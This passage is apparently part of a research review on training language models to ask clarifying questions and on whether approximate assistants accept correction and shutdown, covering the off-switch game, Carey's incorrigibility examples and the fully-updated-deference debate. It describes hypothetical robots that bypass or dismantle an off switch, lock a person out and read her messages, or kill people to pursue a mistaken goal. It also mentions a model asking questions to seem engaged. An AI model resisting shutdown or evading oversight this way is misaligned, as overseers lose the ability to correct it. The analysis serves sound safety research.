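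### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who wants a document, a program or the solution to a math problem. For each possible reply, the training program simulates a few more turns and scores the whole conversation:

R = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

The second term penalizes long conversations by λ per token, and another language model judges interactivity. A reply's reward is the average of R over the simulated continuations. This resembles the search in AssistanceZero, except that the simulation happens only during training.

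Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the original model, with and without a prompt that encouraged questions.

| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs (% that pass the tests) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Math (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The trained model also wrote less, using 2,000 tokens per document conversation instead of 2,490. Its interactivity score on documents doubled from 46 to 92 out of 100, a much larger improvement than in the documents themselves. Because interactivity was directly rewarded, some of the new questions may serve to make the model seem engaged.

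### Learning from a teacher that knows the preferences

In these conversations the assistant only talks. Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, created the breakfast simulation in which REVOIR later did better with fewer questions, and there the assistant can open cupboards and cook as well as ask. A language model with a list of preferences plays the person. The training method, Reflection-DPO, uses a teacher that can see this list and a student that can't:

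1. The student works through a breakfast, and at each step the teacher picks the action it would take instead.
2. If the two differ, the student writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action.
3. The program keeps the question if it raises the probability that the student would take that action by more than a set amount. Otherwise it keeps the teacher's action, provided the student was reasonably likely to take it.
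4. DPO trains the student to prefer what the program kept over its own first choice.

The third step resembles the value of information because it measures whether a question makes the right action more probable. But the formula leaves out the person's reply, so "Would you like almonds?" can pass just by mentioning almonds.

For new people, training raised the share of satisfied preferences from 34.3 to 42.9 percent, and the model asked about four times as many questions. Without the question-writing step, the share fell to 16.5 percent, well below the share for a model that never asked. The teacher never needs to ask, so a student that only copies it learns to act on preferences it hasn't been told about.

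This method can also teach a model to postpone asking. In Alice's kitchen, the teacher and the student both start with the plain crust, so the method adds no question to the data there. It adds one where they first differ, when the teacher reaches for blueberries and the student for apples. If cherry pie needed its own crust and Alice wanted cherry, they would differ at the crust, and the method would put the question there. But if Alice were about to board a plane, the method would still put the question at the filling, when she could no longer answer.

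Patel and colleagues observed something like this pattern. The trained model explored the kitchen first and asked about details as they came up, such as which nuts to use once it knew the person liked nuts. The untrained versions asked general questions at the start and fewer questions later. The observation comes from reading the transcripts, and the study didn't vary when an answer was needed.

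### Credit for a chain of questions

Rewarding the final result has an advantage over REVOIR's one-step calculation because it gives a model credit for a whole series of questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that the values of successive questions add up to the total improvement. "Is it apple?" raises the value of the pie from 5 to 8, and a follow-up about blueberry raises it to 10, so the two are worth 5 together. A model trained on the final pie gets credit for both, so it could learn to ask four yes-or-no questions about 16 pies even though the first isn't worth its penalty by itself.

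Training may not find such a chain of questions. In one run of a standard reinforcement learning method on Khebour and Krishnaswamy's jacket game, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice games. By the end of the run, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or three.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to help people describe images. They removed up to 15 details from a long description, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played a user who knew the full version. The reward was the share of missing details that the assistant recovered. With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised recovery from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. With no questions allowed, recovery stayed at about 14 percent, so the improvement came from better questions, not just better guessing.

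The trained model was worse at deciding how many questions to ask. When it could stop at any point and was allowed two questions per missing detail, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. Questions had no penalty, so it gained nothing by stopping. In training, the program had always fixed the number of questions, so the model had never practiced this decision.

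Long tasks with tools make it harder to tell which turn deserves credit. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for customer service and travel bookings, and blanked out up to 40 percent of the sentences in the simulated user's replies. Telling the agents to expect incomplete replies made them ask five times as often after a gap, but hardly changed their success. Training with incomplete replies didn't reliably help either. The standard method gives every turn the same credit, so a useful question gets no more credit than a repeated failed search.

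In the paper's alternative, the agent writes down before each action what it needs, what is still missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. For the smaller of two models, success with the hardest users on the booking tasks rose from 72.0 to 76.8 percent. The written record is a crude form of belief, without probabilities, so this approach restores some of the structure that a pure habit lacks.

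*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that accounts for the task's outcome, the user's effort in answering questions, and the user's preferences. On software and web research tasks, the trained agents scored an average of 16.7 points higher than strong models including GPT-5, and asked more targeted questions. This training method is among the closest of these to the exact calculation, because asking a question increases the reward only if the benefit outweighs the effort of answering.

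### Asking too much or too little on new tasks

Training a model to ask questions can also make it ask unnecessary ones. Wu and colleagues trained a CollabLLM model on programming, then tested it on questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the original model, but also on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. Reflection-DPO's model asked four or five more questions per breakfast than there were relevant preferences, which Patel and colleagues attribute to the lack of a penalty for asking.

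Allowing more questions can also lower success. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, raising the maximum number of questions from zero to a moderate level increased success from about 15 to over 21 percent, but raising it further reduced success.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a model trained to ask about financial tables. On two sets of general knowledge questions, the model asked for clarification only 5.6 and 9.4 percent of the time, and it answered about as well as before. The paper counts this as restraint, but the second set consists of real search questions of the kind Zhang and colleagues used, more than half of which human annotators had found ambiguous. The 9.4 percent rate suggests instead that the model's tendency to ask mostly failed to transfer.

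### Tests with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people and found that agents succeeded more often with the simulators, whose feedback was also uniformly positive. An assistant trained on such feedback gets no sign that its questions have become tiresome. The choice of simulator can also matter, as STaR-GATE's win rate peaked at 65 percent when one alternative model played the user and 62 percent when another did.

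Two studies of writing assistants differ on whether the training helps people. In Wu and colleagues' study, 201 people wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM finished 10.4 percent faster and were more satisfied than those who used the original model, though some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* used a similar procedure with 283 people. They preferred an assistant trained with a language model playing the user to the untrained one only 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had been trained on real users' messages, the figure was 58 percent.

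The studies used different models, rewards and training methods, so each result could be right for its own setup. They also measured how much people liked the whole assistant, so an assistant could win by writing a better draft without asking a better question. For training in general, the second study is more informative because it changed only the simulator. It found that a larger simulator produced a better assistant when the simulator was trained on human messages, but not when it was a role-playing model.

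The best evidence about the questions themselves comes from a preregistered study of 76 people by Pranav M R and colleagues. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered questions until they wanted to stop. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images closer to the original. Both the questions and the answers were longer with the trained assistant.

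This result shows that better questions can transfer from simulated users to people. Both versions kept asking until the participant ended the conversation, so the result doesn't show that the assistant could tell when to stop. The photograph also gave every participant a fixed goal to consult, which someone choosing a pie doesn't have.

### When a question or a mistake costs something different

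A model can learn to treat users differently only if the difference between them is visible in the conversation and varies during training. Suppose half of the simulated Alices in training are demanding and half are easygoing, and nothing they type shows which they are. Asking gains 4 points with a demanding Alice, who values a wrong pie at 0, and loses 0.75 with an easygoing one, who values it at 9.5. The average gain is 1.625, so the model learns to ask everyone. If nine in ten are easygoing, the average is −0.275, and it learns to ask no one. If the easygoing ones say "anything is fine", it can learn to treat them differently.

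The jacket game suggests that the learned rule can be simple. Over 99 percent of the trained assistants' decisions fitted the rule "ask while more than one candidate is left". This rule works well there because a question subtracts only 0.1 from the score. With two equally likely jackets, a guess is worth 0 on average, so if a question subtracted more than 1, the assistant should guess, but one that had learned only this rule would still ask.

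The best questions also change when users are impatient. An assistant that expects Alice to walk away should ask the most valuable question first. Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version of an assistant with users who could stop answering at any point and another with patient users. With impatient users, the first version did no better than the second, recovering 65.9 percent of the missing details compared with 69.1 percent, so adding variety to the simulation is not always enough.

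The same applies to corrections. In Zhang and colleagues' training, the first answer is final, so a wrong guess always fails. If Alice can object when the robot sets out the apples, starting is worth 9.5 and asking 9, but this training doesn't teach a model to start. CollabLLM's simulated users correct mistakes, and the reward includes what follows, so its model could learn to rely on corrections when they take little effort. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

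| Behavior | Language model trained to ask |
|---|---|
| Relevant asking | Distorted: often relevant on familiar tasks, but fitted to the costs and users in training |
| Postponed asking | Distorted in Reflection-DPO: waits for the step that needs the answer, even if Alice is leaving; untested in training on conversation alone |
| Keeping options open | Untested |
| Caution | Untested |
| Learning from behavior | Kept for answers; untested for what people do without speaking |
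| Deference | Untested |

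## Accepting correction and shutdown when the belief is approximate

An assistant that asks good questions may still carry on when someone tells it to stop. In Alice's kitchen, the exact robot stops when she objects because her objection is evidence about what she wants. But a robot that expects an objection could act before she can make one, or take away her means of stopping it. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on the same calculation it uses to decide when to ask a question, so an approximation that distorts one decision can distort the other.

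### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
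- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than E[U] or 0, and it is more than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't lower the expected reward of someone who uses it well.

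Suppose the robot wants to pour an old bottle of brandy into the pie filling. There is a 0.8 probability that Alice would love this, in which case pouring is worth 10, and a 0.2 probability that she has been saving the bottle, in which case pouring is worth −20. She is in the kitchen, can switch the robot off, and doesn't mind if it announces the plan first. Acting without deferring is worth 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 20 = 4. If the robot defers, Alice allows the brandy in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 · 10 = 8. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, which gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

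People make mistakes, however. If Alice makes the wrong decision with probability p, deferring is worth

8 · (1 − p) − 4 · p = 8 − 12p

which is more than 4 only while p is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

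Their own calculations assume a noisily rational human, who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, Alice would allow the brandy 73 percent of the time in the good case and 12 percent in the bad one, and deferring would be worth 5.4. With β at 20, deferring would be worth 3.9, which is less than acting is worth, so the robot should act.

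If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(override)

The slope is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and P(override) is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because people's decisions depend on what they want. The second is what it would lose if overrides happened at random. The gain is multiplied by the variance, so a robot that is nearly certain about U gains little to offset the risk of human error.

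*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Five numbers are also enough in the brandy example: the two payoffs, the probability of the bad one, and Alice's error rate in each case. An approximate belief can therefore lead to the right decision. But it must include the bad outcome, and the robot must know that Alice's decision depends on whether the outcome would be bad. A robot that knew only that she presses the switch 20 percent of the time would value deferring at 0.8 · 4 = 3.2, so it would bypass her.

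### What each shortcut does with the brandy

Suppose Alice makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, so deferring is worth 6.8. The table shows what each planning method does when given the same three choices, and the average value of the result to her.

| Method | What the robot does | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Defers | 6.8 |
| QMDP | Defers | 6.8 |
| Average reward, treated as certain | Acts | 4 |
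| Likeliest goal | Acts | 4 |
| Entropy threshold of 1 bit | Acts | 4 |
| Sampling one goal | Acts 80% of the time, otherwise switches itself off | 3.2 |
| Five sampled rewards, averaged | Acts 33% of the time, otherwise defers | 5.9 |
| Five sampled rewards, minimum | Acts 33% of the time, otherwise switches itself off | 1.3 |

A robot that replaces its belief with the average reward treats the brandy as worth exactly 4. It expects Alice to allow the action unless she makes a mistake, so it values deferring at 3.6, less than acting. Even if she never made mistakes, deferring would only tie with acting. Planning with the average is correct when the robot will learn nothing more, but here it would learn from Alice's decision. The likeliest-goal planner makes the same error with a value of 10. The threshold fails because the entropy of this belief, 0.72 bits, falls below it.

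The ensemble's result depends on which reward models are drawn. If five are drawn independently from the belief, there is a 0.8⁵ chance, or 33 percent, that none represents the case in which Alice is saving the bottle. The robot then treats the brandy as certainly worth 10 and bypasses her. Real reward models share many of their errors, so they could all miss the bad case more than 33 percent of the time.

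When at least one model does include the bad case, averaging the scores almost always leads the robot to defer to Alice. Taking the minimum, an extremely cautious rule, leads it to switch itself off, which makes it harmless but doesn't make it listen to her. In the worst model the brandy is always harmful, so Alice can only affect the outcome by mistakenly allowing it, and deferring scores −2.

QMDP gets this decision right. Once the robot defers to Alice, it has no further choices to make, so its false assumption that it will soon know the goal doesn't cause an error.

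Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that designers can strengthen a robot's incentive to defer by exaggerating its uncertainty, but that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because the exaggerated uncertainty also made it worse at picking which one to propose.

### How obedience changes as a robot learns

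*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that forms its belief about U by learning what a person values from the person's orders. In each round of the simulations, the person ordered one of ten actions, and the robot could follow the order or choose another action. An action's value was a weighted sum of ten features. The person knew the weights but sometimes ordered an action that wasn't the best.

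Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its average belief never does worse, in expectation, than one that obeys every order, and that it does better if the person makes mistakes, though only by disobeying. As the robot learned, its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that really were best. When the person was less reliable, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying, but it learned more slowly because the orders were weaker evidence.

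One method that needs less computation is maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable and ignores the starting belief. Suppose the robot is 98 percent sure that Alice wants apple pie and gives the other two pies 1 percent each. She orders cherry, which she would do with probability 0.8 if she wanted cherry and 0.1 if she wanted something else. A robot that updates its belief exactly still puts apple at about 92 percent, so it treats the order as a slip and bakes apple. A maximum-likelihood robot bakes cherry because it compares only the probabilities of the order, 0.8 and 0.1.

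Milli and colleagues proved that this robot follows a person's first order whenever at least one robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would. It also doesn't need to know how error-prone the person is, because in their model a wrong assumption about the error rate multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The exact robot has neither guarantee.

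Timing explains why this result differs from the brandy example, in which relying on a single estimate removed the reason to defer. Milli and colleagues' robot hears the order before it forms its estimate, and a single estimate can respond strongly to a correction the robot has already received. The robot with the brandy has to decide whether Alice will have a say at all, and a single estimate gives it no reason to wait for her correction.

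A single estimate also doesn't show what remains uncertain after a correction. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) considers a robot that carries coffee and doesn't know whether to avoid a laptop, a table or both. If someone pushes its arm away from the laptop, the robot may still have learned little about the table. A robot that keeps a distribution over preferences can invite a correction about the table, or avoid the table once nobody is around to correct it.

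Milli and colleagues also gave the maximum-likelihood robot the wrong list of features. With extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than it would have been with the right list, and it still eventually outperformed a robot that obeyed every order. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a longer list, but Bobu and colleagues warn that missing features are harder to notice in a longer list.

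Milli and colleagues' test for missing features uses the guarantee about first orders. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds, then checks, for each order separately, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the action it was ordered to take. With the right features, this should nearly always happen. If it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying from then on. In simulation, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when the list was complete.

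### When the error is in the robot's program

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the assumption that the robot's reward function is correct apart from a few unknown values. In the main example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the human knows which. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot mistakes the −50 for +54.

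The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. This loses 50 points in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5. The robot can earn at most 2 points in any game, so its average is negative even if the human gives the best possible orders.

In the kitchen, a sign error could make the robot think that the brandy is worth either 10 or 20. Its belief would have the same entropy as before, but shutting down is worth 0, so the robot would see no reason to do it under either value. Nothing Alice could do would persuade it to stop, and an off switch wouldn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Goal uncertainty therefore supports deference only if the robot considers it possible that its action is harmful.

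Carey then tried several repairs:

| Design | Best average the human can achieve |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Below 0 |
| The program forces the robot to obey | 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid situations where the switch works | Below 0 |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| The same, with as much reward for shutting down as for continuing, if avoiding the switch has a small cost | 0.9 |
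| The same equal reward, if avoiding the switch brings a small benefit | Below 0 |

The large reward fails because it also makes robots without a sign error shut down, so no work gets done. The equal reward is a simple version of utility indifference, the idea that a robot should lose nothing by shutting down. It works only while the robot has no other reason to avoid the switch. If the robot could gain even slightly by using the switch's parts for something else, it would dismantle the switch.

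Carey also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, then performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has passed the test and will never shut down.

Carey contrived these examples so that the error would be fatal. They still bear directly on approximate systems, because the theorem about deference applies only if no approximation excludes the possibility that matters. People want an off switch for cases in which this kind of error has occurred.

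### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that deference based on uncertainty disappears once the assistant has learned all it expects to learn. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the off-switch game paper.

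The objection adds a fourth choice to the game, in which the robot keeps the human away from the switch, learns what the human wants in some other way, and then acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, since in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.

In the kitchen, the robot could lock Alice out and read her messages to find out whether she is saving the brandy. If the messages are certain to settle the question, locking her out and reading them is worth 8 points, compared with 6.8 for deferring to someone who makes mistakes 10 percent of the time. The robot therefore locks her out unless doing so subtracts more than 1.2 points. It has this incentive before it reads anything, because it can foresee that it will learn the answer.

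If the robot's model is right, locking Alice out serves her better, and the calculation already includes any distress this causes her. The danger is that the model is wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favorite color, and is unsure only about the color. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what color they like, then kills them and makes the paperclips.

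Russell gave three replies that bear on shutdown:

- An assistant should start from a weak prior that rules out no plausible goal. It will then act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while it learns. It can become certain of something false only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero.
- "Keep observing" is an action like any other. If it could do any harm, the robot has a reason to announce it and let people refuse. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no problem.
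- Suppose the prior excludes people's true goal but includes one so similar that pursuing it would give them 99.9 percent of the possible value. That is probably far more than they could achieve by themselves.

Yudkowsky answered that the robot stops learning when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of getting it, which can happen before it is certain. He thinks that with any learning rule people currently know how to write, the robot's belief at that point would be far from what people value. He added that a perfect rule would produce a robot that never needs correction, which is different from a robot that accepts it.

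Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that no evidence can correct. Yudkowsky's argument holds if it could, and Russell's holds otherwise, so the disagreement is more about priors than about the mathematics of deference.

Approximation makes Yudkowsky's premise more plausible. An exact reasoner with a broad prior may take a long time to finish learning, but a robot with a short list of possible goals can finish after a few observations. In the pie example, the robot became sure that Alice wanted cherry when she wanted rhubarb. That mistake is minor, but it shows how an ordinary shortcut can assign zero probability to the truth.

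QMDP creates a special form of this problem because it overestimates what the robot will soon know. If the robot can lock Alice out and wait without penalty, QMDP scores that option at 8, even when there are no messages to read. Deferring to Alice scores 6.8, so the robot locks her out of the decision and leaves the brandy in the bottle.

A robot that takes people's moves too literally can be uncorrectable for a while even if the true goal is on its list of possible goals, as in the block-building example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

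### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player some private information and shows that even a robot that computes its belief exactly sometimes shouldn't defer to the perfectly rational human it is helping.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. The robot has code that suits one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the robot doesn't run the code, the payoff is 0.

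| Operating system | Payoff of running old code | Payoff of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the robot always defers. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average payoff from agreeing is −1, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, because the average is 2. Always deferring therefore earns 1 point on average.

The pair do better if the robot runs old code without asking and defers only when it has new code. Running the old code earns 1 on average. Because the robot never defers on old code, the person can infer from a deferral that the code is new, and they allow it only on version 2.0. The overall average is now 1.75.

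If the robot could tell the human which code it had, it could always defer and the pair would earn 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that the robot can always defer without loss if the human has all the robot's relevant information, and never needs to defer if the robot has all of the human's.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information or letting the robot communicate more can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always defers if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the best robot runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also constructed games in which letting the robot send one more message changes the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. They leave open how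 often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

The robot in these games meets its own standard because it earns the human more reward. But the reward function may omit things the human cares about, and the human has lost the chance to object. An approximate assistant could match the exact solution and still accept shutdown less readily than its designers want. Finding the best pair of policies is also NP-hard, so practical systems would have to approximate that too.

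### Deference as a separate rule

Designers could instead make deference independent of what the robot believes about the goal. Carey favors a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, but Carey leaves open how to achieve this.

In the brandy example, a fixed rule of always deferring can lower the robot's score. A robot that follows it earns 8 − 12p points, where p is the probability that Alice makes a mistake. If she makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, the robot earns 6.8, the same as the exact solution. If she makes mistakes half of the time, it earns 2, when acting without deferring would have earned 4. By comparison, a robot that relies on a single estimate loses 2.8 points when Alice's error rate is 10 percent. The rule is therefore a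 good choice when designers trust the people who can switch the robot off more than they trust the robot's belief.

Some recent proposals don't rely on uncertainty alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI systems must represent uncertainty to defer to people, but also that commands to shut down should have strict priority over all other tasks. On a non-Archimedean scale of value, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so no number of pies would justify ignoring Alice's "stop". Taken literally, strict priority could lead a robot to give up baking altogether if doing so raised its chance of hearing a shutdown command by one in a billion.

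Other proposals don't rely on goal uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a change that designers can apply to any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. By contrast, the off-switch result requires an agent that already tries to serve a human's utility function, which the paper calls a difficult open problem. The transformation covers shutting down on request. The original goal must still ensure that people know enough to decide when to request a shutdown, and that the shutdown does no harm, such as starting a fire by leaving a pie in the oven.

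*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two more ways to get an agent to accept correction and shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, which doesn't rank a longer run against a shorter one and so has no reason to resist early shutdown. Paul Christiano proposes rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance during training, which might make deference a stable trait.

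Christiano's route fits language models best, because developers already shape their behavior through training. But a model trained to stop on command might do so however sure it is of the user's goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, Matsnev, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured when language models ask for clarification, but none tested whether a model accepts a command to stop more readily when it is less sure of the user's goal.
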